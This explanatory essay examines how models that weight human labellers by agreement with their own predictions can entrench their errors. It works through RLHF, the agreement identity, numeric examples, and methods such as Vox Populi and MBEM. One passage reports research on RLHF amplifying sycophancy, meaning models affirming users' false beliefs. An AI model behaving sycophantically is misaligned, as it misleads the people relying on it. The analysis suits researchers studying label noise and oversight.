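# Self-confirmation when a model judges its human labellers by their agreement with its own outputs

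## How systems that learn from people judge the people

Many machine-learning systems learn from people's answers to questions such as what a photograph shows, whether a post is abusive, or which of two replies is better. The people who supply the answers are called labellers, and the model in training is called the learner. Some labellers make far more mistakes than others, so developers often estimate how much to trust each one and give more weight to the answers of those they trust more. One easy way to make that estimate is to compare a labeller's answers with the learner's own predictions. This can cause self-confirmation, in which the learner's error raises the weight of answers that repeat it, and those answers then preserve the error.

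### Labels, comparisons and reward models

In the simplest arrangement, a labeller looks at an item and picks a label for it from a fixed list. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Ford Motor Company, where technicians sort warranty claims into set categories. Far more claims arrive than the technicians can read, so a classifier learns from their work how to sort the rest.

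Labelling is different for chatbots, because writing the ideal reply to a prompt is hard, while saying which of two replies is better is fairly easy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on replies from several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label records that the labeller preferred the second reply.

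From many such comparisons a developer trains a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a labeller preferring reply A to reply B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then tunes the language model, called the policy, to write replies that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Either the reward model or the policy can be the learner in the sense used here.

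Labellers' mistakes in comparing replies carry through to the score and then to the chatbot's behaviour. When several people judge the same replies, the developer also has to combine their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step, with majority rule as one way to do it. Majority rule gives every labeller equal weight, and there are good reasons to doubt that every labeller deserves it.

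### Why labellers differ

Some of the difference is skill. Ford's technicians vary in experience, and some misfile claims that others would file correctly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, each coded 20 texts from a published study. They agreed with human coders less than language models did. That gap may reflect care as much as skill, since skimming a text leads to much the same wrong answer as failing to understand it.

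Crowdsourcing platforms generally pay by the answer. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that this rewards speed even at the expense of accuracy.

Dataset makers also judge whether labellers are honest. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets whose makers had marked suspected spammers: 19 of 123 labellers in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Most of the suspected spammers had answer patterns similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset of preference comparisons, reports removing more than 350 labellers who had failed several checks. The grounds for removal included pasted explanations and the suspected use of AI to write them.

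It is hard to say how common that last habit is among people who only click on a preferred reply, but there is better evidence about written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing machine-written responses. A labeller who passes on a language model's answer may also pass on mistakes that the learner makes.

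Labellers can disagree without any of them being wrong, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Any scheme for ranking labellers determines, explicitly or implicitly, which of them count as mistaken.

### Reliability weights and confusion matrices

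A reliability weight sets how much a labeller's answer counts in a vote or in training. Accuracy, the share of items the labeller gets right, can mislead badly as the only basis for this weight, though it is the obvious choice.

Suppose two people check 100 posts, of which 10 are harmful. One of them reads each post and tends to err on the side of caution. A confusion matrix sets out how she answers for each true answer:

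| True answer | She answers "harmful" | She answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 10% |
| Harmless | 20% | 80% |

One labeller catches 9 of the 10 harmful posts and clears 72 of the 90 harmless ones, so she is right 81 times out of 100. Her colleague clicks "harmless" every time without reading and is right 90 times. His confusion matrix reveals the problem, because it shows that he labels all of the harmless posts correctly and none of the harmful ones. He is also the sort of spammer that Fleisig and colleagues could identify.

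Another way to turn the matrix into a weight is to average the cells on the diagonal, where the answer matches the truth, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. By that rule the reader scores 0.85 and the clicker 0.5. They then divide each score by the total for everyone who took a side on the item, which here gives the reader 63% of the weight and the clicker 37%. They object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method uses the weighted votes to measure consensus, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.03 for a 3-to-2 split among equally reliable labellers. Comparisons with little consensus affect the policy less.

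Khetan and colleagues instead use the whole matrix to calculate how probable each possible true answer is, given the labeller's answer. They then train the learner towards each possible answer in proportion to its probability. When the reader above answers "harmful", she is right 9 times in 27, so the chance that the post is harmful rises from one in ten to one in three. When the clicker answers "harmless", the chance stays at one in ten, because his answers carry no information and this method therefore gives them no influence.

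### What to compare the answers with

This arithmetic requires knowing the true answers, and a developer who knew them would have little need for labellers. Developers instead compare each labeller with a substitute for the truth, called a yardstick. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the labeller gives the same answer as the yardstick. It equals accuracy only when the yardstick is always right.

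The most direct way to judge labellers is to test them on gold items, which have correct answers set in advance and independently of the learner. The system's designers may supply those answers themselves or pay experts to do so.

A labeller can also be judged against other labellers, provided that several people answer the same items. Huang and colleagues guess the true preferences from the votes, use those guesses to estimate each labeller's confusion matrix, revise the guesses using the matrices, and repeat until the estimates stabilise.

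A third way to judge labellers is to compare their answers to the same item on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person in the PRISM data who had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items in the same data, each rated by a single person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart.

Later events sometimes show whether a labeller was right. A workshop may open up the part that a technician blamed and find out whether it was faulty. Similarly, a stated preference ought to match what the person later chooses, and Ghafouri and colleagues count predicting actual choices as one mark of a genuine preference.

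The remaining option is to judge labellers against the learner's current predictions. Khetan and colleagues built their method on this comparison. Ahadi and colleagues mention it as an option for items kept out of training, but they estimate labeller accuracy from gold items.

Judging labellers by their agreement with the model is attractive partly because it saves money. Gold items need experts and repeated answers take up paid time, whereas the model produces predictions anyway. The larger advantage is that the method can be used when each item has only one label. Methods that compare labellers with one another usually begin by taking the majority answer as true. With one label per item, that label is the majority answer, so every labeller appears perfect. Developers often want single labels because a budget of 9,000 labels covers 9,000 items at one label each, but only 3,000 at three each.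 In work such as medical imaging or legal review, a second opinion may also be too slow or expensive to get at all.

A model trained on unreliable labels can estimate who is unreliable by comparing each person's labels with its own predictions. Khetan and colleagues explain this with a pool of two types of labeller, the "hammer", who is always right, and the "spammer", who picks at random. The model can learn the pattern that connects items to the hammers' labels, but the spammers' labels have no such pattern. After training, its predictions should therefore match the hammers' labels more often than the spammers', as long as each person has labelled enough items and the model has not memorised every label it received.

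Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. For example, a word might be an insult in most places but a friendly greeting in one region, and the learner might mark every post containing it as harmful. Labellers from elsewhere make the same mistake, but labellers from the region do not. Scoring labellers against the learner's predictions therefore makes those who misread the word appear more reliable than those who know it. The next round of training gives more weight to the labellers who misread it, so the learner's error appears to have stronger human support. A mistake that the learner and a labeller make on the same items more often than chance would produce is called a shared error, and comparing the labeller with the learner cannot distinguish it from competence. This loop does not always form, but when it does, the agreement rate will not reveal the problem because the loop itself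 raises agreement.

### Three problems that look similar

A model can entrench its own mistakes with no people involved. In self-training, the learner's outputs serve directly as its next training targets. Researchers use the term confirmation bias when incorrect targets reinforce the model's errors, according to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026). In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that reached its own most common answer. On a set of 17,398 problems, the model's accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did under training with the true answers. It peaked after some 400 to 600 steps and then fell, and in the end the model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. It is still unsettled when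 such training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a model's consensus with itself offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". Self-confirmation through labellers is less direct. People keep supplying fresh answers, some of them right, and the error survives only if the weights given to labellers keep the right answers from counting. It is also harder to notice, because every label in the training data came from a person.

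Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to the labellers. If they favour replies that endorse the asker's view, the reward model learns to score agreement above correction, and tuning the policy for high scores amplifies the tendency. Here the labellers' bias shapes the model, whereas in self-confirmation the model's errors affect which labellers it treats as reliable. Sycophancy can therefore arise even when every labeller counts equally. The two could still compound each other, because a reward model that favours agreeable replies would rate labellers who share that preference as more reliable.

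Majority rule causes the most closely related problem. A majority can outvote a minority that happens to be right, and schemes that judge labellers by one another can remove the minority altogether. Fleisig and colleagues tested three such filters on their two datasets and found that they often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of the labellers, the average label drifted away from that of the genuine ones. These filters involve no model and compare labellers only with other people. When a model weights labellers by their agreement with its own outputs, a few people who share its error can outweigh many who do not. For example, one labeller with a weight of 0.9 outvotes four with weights of 0.2 each. The two problems often have the same origin, however. Khetan and colleagues train their first model on the majority vote, or on the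 raw labels where each item has only one, so the model can learn a mistake that most labellers make before it is used to score any of them.

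## What agreement with the model measures

On items with two possible answers, such as "harmful" and "harmless", a labeller agrees with the learner when both are right and when both are wrong, so a shared mistake raises the agreement rate as much as a shared correct answer. If the learner is right on 80% of items, a labeller who never makes a mistake agrees with it 80% of the time, while one who copies its answers without looking at the items agrees 100% of the time. Most labellers fall between these extremes, and a short formula gives the agreement rate for all of them.

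### The agreement identity

Let a be the labeller's accuracy and m the learner's. If the labeller's chance of being right didn't depend on whether the learner was right, both would be right on a share a × m of the items. In practice the two are often connected, so let c be the actual share minus a × m, which is the covariance between the labeller being right and the learner being right.

Both are right, then, on a share am + c. The share on which both are wrong is 1 − a − m plus the share on which both are right, which comes to (1 − a)(1 − m) + c. Adding the two shares gives the agreement rate:

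agreement rate = am + (1 − a)(1 − m) + 2c

When the labeller and the learner err independently, c is zero. It is positive when they tend to err on the same items and negative when they tend to err on different ones. If some photographs are blurred, people and models will both do worse on those, which makes c positive even if they share no misunderstanding.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) reached an equivalent equation in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, where they tried to work out how accurate several classifiers were without using any correct answers. They wrote it in terms of mistakes:

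agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both err. Replacing e₁ with 1 − a, e₂ with 1 − m and e₁₂ with (1 − a)(1 − m) + c turns this equation into the one above. As *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out, the error rates do not determine the correlation term, c. A developer who compares a labeller with the learner therefore observes one number that depends on three unknowns.

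With more than two possible answers, a labeller and a learner can both be wrong and still disagree, so mistakes on the same item raise their agreement rate only when both give the same wrong answer.

### When the ranking is right and when it reverses

If c is zero for every labeller, the identity simplifies to:

agreement rate = (1 − m) + (2m − 1)a

As long as the learner is right more than half the time, 2m − 1 is positive and a more accurate labeller gets a higher score. This is the argument for judging people by the model. But the differences between labellers' scores shrink as the learner gets less accurate. If the learner is right 80% of the time, a ten-point difference in labeller accuracy becomes a six-point difference in agreement. If it is right 60% of the time, the difference in agreement is two points, which is less than the random variation in a score based on 100 items (roughly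 five points either way). At 50% every labeller gets the same score, and below that the ranking reverses.

The simplified formula also implies that, without shared errors, no labeller can agree with the learner more often than the learner is right. A higher agreement rate is therefore a sign of shared error. To check for this, the developer has to know the learner's accuracy from some other source.

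Now suppose that labeller 1 is more accurate than labeller 2, but labeller 2 shares more errors with the learner. Writing out the identity for each and comparing the two shows that labeller 1 gets the lower score whenever

(2m − 1)(a₁ − a₂) < 2(c₂ − c₁)

The left side is the credit labeller 1 earns for being more accurate, which the learner's own mistakes reduce. The right side is the credit labeller 2 earns for sharing more of those mistakes. If every labeller has the same c, the right side is zero and the ranking is correct however large c is. The ranking therefore goes wrong only when some labellers share more errors with the learner than others.

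### Two experts and a third labeller

Suppose there are 1,000 items with two possible answers. The learner is right on 800 and wrong on 200, all of one kind, such as posts containing the regional greeting that the learner misclassifies as an insult. Two experts label every item. Each is right 95% of the time, independently of the learner and of the other expert. A third labeller is also right on 95% of the 800, but repeats the learner's error on 90% of the 200.

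Each expert agrees with the learner on 760 of the 800 items and on the 10 of the 200 where both are wrong, for an agreement rate of 0.77. The third labeller agrees on 760 of the 800 and 180 of the 200, for a rate of 0.94. In the identity, c is zero for the experts and 0.136 for the third labeller. The experts' greater accuracy adds 0.6 × 0.17, or about 0.10, to their agreement rate relative to the third labeller's, while the errors the third labeller shares with the learner add 0.27 to the third labeller's rate.

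The developer still has to turn these scores into reliability weights. A standard choice is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the labeller's accuracy. If labellers err independently, an answer from someone who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 19, and taking logarithms allows the votes to be added up. A developer who does not know the accuracies might put the agreement rates in their place:

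| Labeller | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Weight from agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Third labeller | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2.75 |

The two experts have a combined weight of 2.42, so the third labeller outvotes them even when they agree with each other. The weighted vote always gives the third labeller's answer and is right on 780 items, or 78%.

A plain majority vote does far better, with about 97.7% of labels correct overall. If the third labeller's mistakes on the 800 items are independent of the experts', the majority is right on about 794 of them. On the other 200, the experts usually outvote the third labeller, and the majority is right on about 182. Weights based on the true accuracies would give the same result as the majority vote, because each expert would have a weight of 2.94 and the third labeller 1.27. Scoring the labellers against the learner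 produces about 197 more wrong labels than the majority vote would. The learner's own error is now the label on 180 of the 200 items, and retraining could entrench it.

The damage depends on the weighting formula as well as on the scores. If the developer used the agreement rates as weights, the experts would have a combined weight of 1.54 against the third labeller's 0.94, and the weighted vote would match a plain majority vote. Log-odds weights grow steeply as p approaches 1, so they magnify a high score produced by shared errors. The amount of copying also matters. The third labeller outscores the experts after repeating the learner's error on more than 5% of the 200 items, but does not outvote both of them until the figure passes about 79%. Between those two thresholds, the scores are in the wrong order, but the labels are no worse than those from a majority vote.

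Comparing everyone with everyone else does not necessarily reveal the problem. Platanios and colleagues showed that three classifiers' accuracies can be calculated exactly from their three pairwise agreement rates, provided that their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time. For the learner and the two experts, the calculation correctly gives 80%, 95% and 95%. With the third labeller in place of one expert, the agreement rates are 0.77 between learner and expert, 0.94 between learner and third labeller, and 0.752 between expert and third labeller. The calculation then gives accuracies of 98.6% for the learner, 95.3% for the third labeller and 77.8% for the expert, when the true values are 80%, 78% and 95%. The error cannot be detected from the three rates alone, because a good learner, a good third labeller and a poor expert whose errors were independent would produce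 the same rates.

The 2014 paper offers a more general method for dependent errors. Of all the combinations of error rates that fit the observed agreement, it picks the one with the least dependence. In the example it would choose the same false answer, because that answer involves no dependence. The method worked well on the paper's own data from NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "beverage". Four classifiers relied on different clues, such as spelling or the surrounding words, yet their errors were far from independent. The paper's measure of dependence, which is zero for independent errors, averaged 8.18. The general method still estimated the individual error rates to within about half a percentage point on average, while a version that assumed independence, applied to three of the classifiers, was off by 2.8 points. Dependent errors therefore do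 not always spoil such estimates, but the agreement rates alone cannot rule this out.

### How training affects the score

In the example, the learner's answers were fixed before anyone scored the labellers. Usually the learner has already trained on those labellers' answers, which distorts the comparison in two further ways.

A model can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which used language models to find labelling mistakes in datasets, observes that a model that had memorised a dataset would be more likely to reproduce its errors than to detect them. When the developer scores a labeller on items the model trained on, the labeller's answers are partly being compared with themselves. If the model repeats half of its training labels from memory and predicts the rest with 80% accuracy and independent errors, a labeller who is right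 95% of the time scores 0.885, up from 0.77 without memorisation. One who is right 60% of the time scores 0.78, up from 0.56, so the gap between them halves. If the model memorised everything, all labellers would score 1. Developers can avoid this by using held-out predictions, which come from a model that did not train on the label in question.

Labellers who answer more items also have more influence on the learner's predictions. In one task in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 11 people together gave at least three answers to each of 640 items, or about 175 answers per person. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the regional greeting and each post gets one label. One prolific labeller misreads the word and marks 600 of the posts as harmful, while forty people from the region correctly mark the other 400 as harmless, labelling ten each. Unless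 something else distinguishes the posts, the learner will predict "harmful" for all of them, since that is the more common label. The prolific labeller then agrees with the learner on every post they labelled, while the forty others agree with it on none of theirs. Holding out one post at a time would not change this, because hundreds of the prolific labeller's answers would remain in the training data.

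### Evidence from models compared with models

How much this matters in practice depends on how often errors coincide. The largest studies of this compare language models with one another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some excess over the random rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors inflate an agreement rate whatever their cause.

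Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as correct and scoring the other models by how often their answers matched. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine language models used only their own knowledge to mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong. Using a multiple-choice version of the questions, the researchers measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with each model's, beyond what their accuracies would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part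 of this could arise because good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked a smaller Qwen model above Llama-3.1-70B, marking 71% of the smaller model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama's, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

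A further experiment in the same paper suggests that agreement scoring can discount the most useful labels. Small models labelled data for larger ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes beforehand, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. Both studies also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so a stronger learner is not necessarily a more independent judge of other models' labels.

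These results are directly relevant to labellers who pass off a chatbot's answers as their own. They are only suggestive for people who work unaided, because a person's mistakes may have different causes from a chatbot's.

### Evidence from people compared with models

Researchers need correct answers from another source to measure the errors that people share with a model; reviewing disagreements is not enough. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 records on which its two best models differed from the human annotators, and found that many of the supposed model errors were annotator errors. The paper cautions against raising the models' accuracy on that basis, because nobody had checked the records on which models and annotators agreed, where any shared errors would be.

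Research on this has the longest record in image recognition, where it uses a measure called error consistency. This is the overlap in two parties' successes and failures beyond what chance would produce, divided by the largest such excess possible. On two-answer items, the excess is 2c. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen image classifiers with people and found that the classifiers shared errors with each other even more than people did. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), error consistency between people averaged 0.32, and the models' errors did not resemble people's. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when images are distorted, people share more errors with each other than with almost any model. *LAION-C* (2025) puts error consistency between people and models at 0.15 to 0.45 and presents this as evidence that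 they behave quite differently.

Values in that range are still large enough to distort the scoring of labellers. Suppose that a learner and a labeller are each right on 80% of two-answer items and have an error consistency of 0.3. They then agree on about 78% of items, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. A labeller with independent errors would need to be 96% accurate to reach the same agreement rate.

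Results on language tasks are more mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 models on everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of language models. The two groups' errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events, but only 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments. Forecasts differ from labels because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

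In at least one case, the models' errors were also nearly independent of the humans' errors. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the combined judgment of two specially trained models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. The sample is small, but it shows that c need not be large even when both sides make many mistakes.

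The study by Shi and colleagues is the closest match to the labelling problem. It covers 3,957 items on subjects such as deception by AI systems, unsafe plans and cultural knowledge. The researchers combined three people's answers to each item and compared the result with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model. The human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, whereas independent errors would have produced 13%, so c was about 0.09. A perfect labeller would have agreed with Sonnet on 65.3% of items. The committees would have agreed with it more often than that if they gave the same wrong answer as Sonnet in more than about 70% of the cases where both were wrong. On items with only two possible answers, they always give the same answer when both are wrong. However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models find hard, and a learner that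 makes fewer mistakes can have fewer in common with its labellers.

How often the ranking reverses depends on differences between labellers, which an average c does not show, and these studies do not report c for each person. Shi and colleagues do compare groups, however. Some of their raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, before choosing their own. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, committees of these raters were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for committees without help. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7% with assistance and 62.5% without. These figures imply that c was about 0.14 with assistance and 0.09 without. Committee and model were both right or both wrong on 82% of items with assistance and 72% without. The researchers could not confirm that raters had been assigned to the groups at random, so the assistance may not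 explain the whole difference. But if every item had had only two possible answers, scoring by agreement would have put the assisted committees ten points ahead, although they were slightly less accurate.

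## Scoring labellers against the model's predictions

Developers can use a labeller's agreement rate to decide how much their answers count. Some methods drop low-scoring labellers, and others give their answers less weight. In one method, if a labeller's score is low enough, their approval of an action counts as evidence against it. Self-confirmation depends more on whether anything besides the labellers' own answers can correct the predictions used to score them than on which of these methods is used.

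### Dropping the labellers who disagree

Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Vox Populi*, proposed an early method for datasets with one label per item and a large crowd of labellers. The developer trains a classifier on all the labels, treats its predictions as correct, removes labellers who disagree with them too often, and retrains on the remaining labels. The idea is that fitting one classifier to many people's labels resembles a majority vote, since one person's mistakes have little effect on the overall pattern.

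To justify this, Dekel and Shamir calculated how often a labeller should disagree with the classifier. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of items, and the labeller is wrong on a share e whatever the item, they disagree on a share

p + e(1 − 2p)

This is the agreement identity with c set to zero, written in terms of mistakes. Dekel and Shamir's more general result, for errors that depend on the item, is equivalent to the full identity, with c included. They concluded that disagreement stays closely related to error unless the classifier is highly misleading. That exception can include classifiers that are usually right. In the earlier example of two experts and a third labeller, the learner was right on 80% of items and still ranked the worst labeller first.

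They also proved that pruning can't do much harm, but they measured harm by disagreement with the classifier. Suppose the developer in that example removes everyone who disagrees with the learner on more than 20% of items. This removes both experts, who disagree on 23% of items, and keeps the third labeller, who disagrees on 6%. Average disagreement falls from 17% to 6%, which is consistent with the proof, but the labellers' average error rate doubles from 11% to 22%.

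Another of their results protects good labellers better. A labeller whose disagreement rate exceeds p plus the average labeller's error rate must be worse than average, whatever the pattern of mistakes. In the example that threshold is about 31%, so the rule keeps the experts. It also keeps the third labeller, because it removes only people who disagree with the model very often. Setting the threshold requires some items with known answers, though Dekel and Shamir expected a small set to be enough.

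They tested the method on more than 8,000 pairs of a search query and a web address. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 375 workers had judged whether the addresses were relevant, giving each pair 15 labels. The researchers took the majority of the 15 as the truth and gave the algorithm only one label per pair, chosen at random. About 35% of those labels were wrong. Removing the half of the data from the labellers who disagreed most reduced this to 27%.

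The gain shrank when the researchers split up prolific labellers so that each apparent labeller contributed about 14 labels, and shrank further at about four. Some gain remained because pruning can remove more bad labellers than good ones even when there is no reliable way to judge each individual. The test could not reveal a mistake that most labellers shared, because the researchers defined the majority's answer as correct.

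*Vox Populi* is now mainly of historical interest. Its proofs cover a family of mathematically simple classifiers that does not include neural networks, and its method prunes labellers only once. Dekel and Shamir's companion paper, *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, built the correction into training by reducing bad labellers' influence instead of removing them.

### Model Bootstrapped EM

The method of Khetan and colleagues from 2017 also keeps every labeller, and it repeats the scoring. They called it Model Bootstrapped EM, or MBEM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate two unknowns, here the true answers and the labellers' reliability, by alternating between them. The loop has five steps:

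1. Train the learner on the labels as they stand. If an item has several labels, each answer counts in proportion to its share of the votes.
2. Run the learner on the same items and record its prediction for each.
3. Fill in a confusion matrix for each labeller, with the learner's predictions in place of the true answers.
4. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
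5. Retrain the learner towards those probabilities, then return to step 2.

In step 3, the entry for prediction k and answer s is a simple fraction. Of the labeller's items that the learner put in class k, it is the share that the labeller put in class s. The learner's predictions also supply an estimate of how common each class is. In step 4, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

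(how common k is) × (the labeller's chance of giving this answer when the truth is k)

with one such chance multiplied in for each person who labelled the item. These probabilities then weight the loss in step 5:

loss = sum over k of (probability that k is true) × (penalty for the learner's prediction if k is true)

Khetan and colleagues drew on an earlier method whose weights become very large when a labeller is barely better than chance. MBEM avoids this problem because its weights are probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1.

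The regional greeting from the earlier examples shows how the learner's mistakes enter these calculations. Suppose that two labellers each label 100 posts. In each set, the learner marks 40 posts as harmful, of which 20 really are and 20 only contain the greeting. The labeller from the region gets all 40 right, while the labeller from elsewhere marks them all as harmful. On the remaining 60 posts, which are harmless, each labeller answers "harmful" three times. The labeller from the region is therefore right 97 times out of 100 and the labeller from elsewhere 77 times, but step 3 produces these matrices:

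| Learner's prediction | Region: "harmful" | Region: "harmless" | Elsewhere: "harmful" | Elsewhere: "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

If a post with the greeting has a single label, and the labeller from the region calls it harmless, step 4 still gives it a 26% chance of being harmful. If the labeller from elsewhere calls it harmful, the chance is 93%. When each kind of labeller handles half of the greeting posts, the raw labels are evenly split, but the recalculated chance of harm averages just under 60%. Retraining then pushes the learner towards its original error. With matrices based on the true answers, the average would have been 23%, and retraining would have corrected that error.

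### The guarantee and its conditions

Khetan and colleagues proved that, given enough labels, the error rate of MBEM's learner approaches the lowest that a model of its kind can reach, and every entry in every labeller's estimated matrix is close to its true value. The proof (Theorem 4.1) covers two rounds of the loop on items with two equally common answers.

The labellers must be better than chance on average, and the number of labels needed rises steeply as their average accuracy approaches chance. Their accuracy also affects how fast the learner improves. If all labellers have the same error rate ρ and each item has one label, the upper bound on the learner's excess error contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² when the dataset is large. This factor is about 1.6 for labellers who are 90% accurate and 6.3 for those who are 70% accurate. From this the researchers derived that, on a fixed budget,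 it is best to buy only one label per item if labellers are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments, single labels were also the best choice at much lower accuracy.

The learner must also be able to fit the task well. The best model of the learner's kind may be wrong on up to a quarter of items, but at that rate the theorem's error bound for the confusion matrices is too large to be informative. The bound is at least 16 times the best model's error rate, which comes to 4 at one quarter, while the matrix entries lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee the entries to within 0.1, the best model would have to be wrong on fewer than about 0.6% of items. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, so the method may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

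A third condition is that each labeller's chance of a mistake may depend on the true answer but not on the particular item. The greeting example violates this condition, because someone who misreads one word makes far more mistakes on harmless posts that contain it than on other harmless posts. The theorem therefore does not cover shared errors of this kind.

The proof also assumes that each of the two trainings and two rounds of scoring uses a separate quarter of the data. The published algorithm instead scores labellers on the items that the learner has just trained on, which leaves room for the memorisation problem described earlier. The proof also requires far more labels than are ordinarily collected. For 100 labellers and 95% confidence, it requires at least 4.8 million, or 48,000 from each person.

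### How well MBEM performed

In the main simulation, Khetan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes. They kept 10,000 for testing and generated labels for the other 50,000 from 100 simulated labellers, each either a hammer or a spammer. In a second version, each labeller was a hammer for some classes and a spammer for the rest. The learner was a 20-layer neural network that reached 91.5% accuracy when trained on the true labels.

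With one label per image, or about 500 from each labeller, MBEM clearly beat the alternatives and performed almost as well as a version given the true confusion matrices. Its advantage was smaller when labellers' skill varied by class, and it disappeared when each image had many labels, because comparing labellers with one another then worked just as well. MBEM with single labels again did better in a simulation on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labellers.

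These simulations favoured the method because the learner could start out mostly right and no simulated labeller would systematically share its errors. In one of the CIFAR-10 settings, only a fifth of the labellers were hammers, so about 28% of the labels were correct. But the spammers' mistakes fell evenly across the nine wrong classes, at about 8% each, so the true class was still by far the most common label for any kind of image.

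The test on MS-COCO, a set of photographs with several objects in each, used real people's labels. For each photograph, an average of nine workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object it contained. Khetan and colleagues trained on 35,000 photographs and treated the dataset's final annotations as the truth. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are in the photograph with the share of objects in the photograph that the model reports, and has a maximum of 1.

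| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| EM, which compares labellers only with one another | 0.447 |
| MBEM | 0.451 |
| Final annotations | 0.512 |

MBEM recovered about 23% of the gap between the majority vote and the final annotations, while ordinary EM recovered 18%. With nine labels per photograph, the learner's predictions added little to what could be learned by comparing the labellers with one another. MBEM's advantage grew when the researchers kept fewer labels per photograph, the case it was designed for. But there are then also fewer labels that could reveal a mistake by the learner.

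### Labellers judged by an agent that also earns rewards

Some learners have a source of information besides their labellers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) describes an agent that earns points in a game while people mark some of its moves as right or wrong. An existing algorithm, Advise, could combine the points with one person's verdicts, but the developer had to state in advance how often that person was correct. Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to several people and estimated each person's accuracy during play. They call this accuracy consistency and write it as C.

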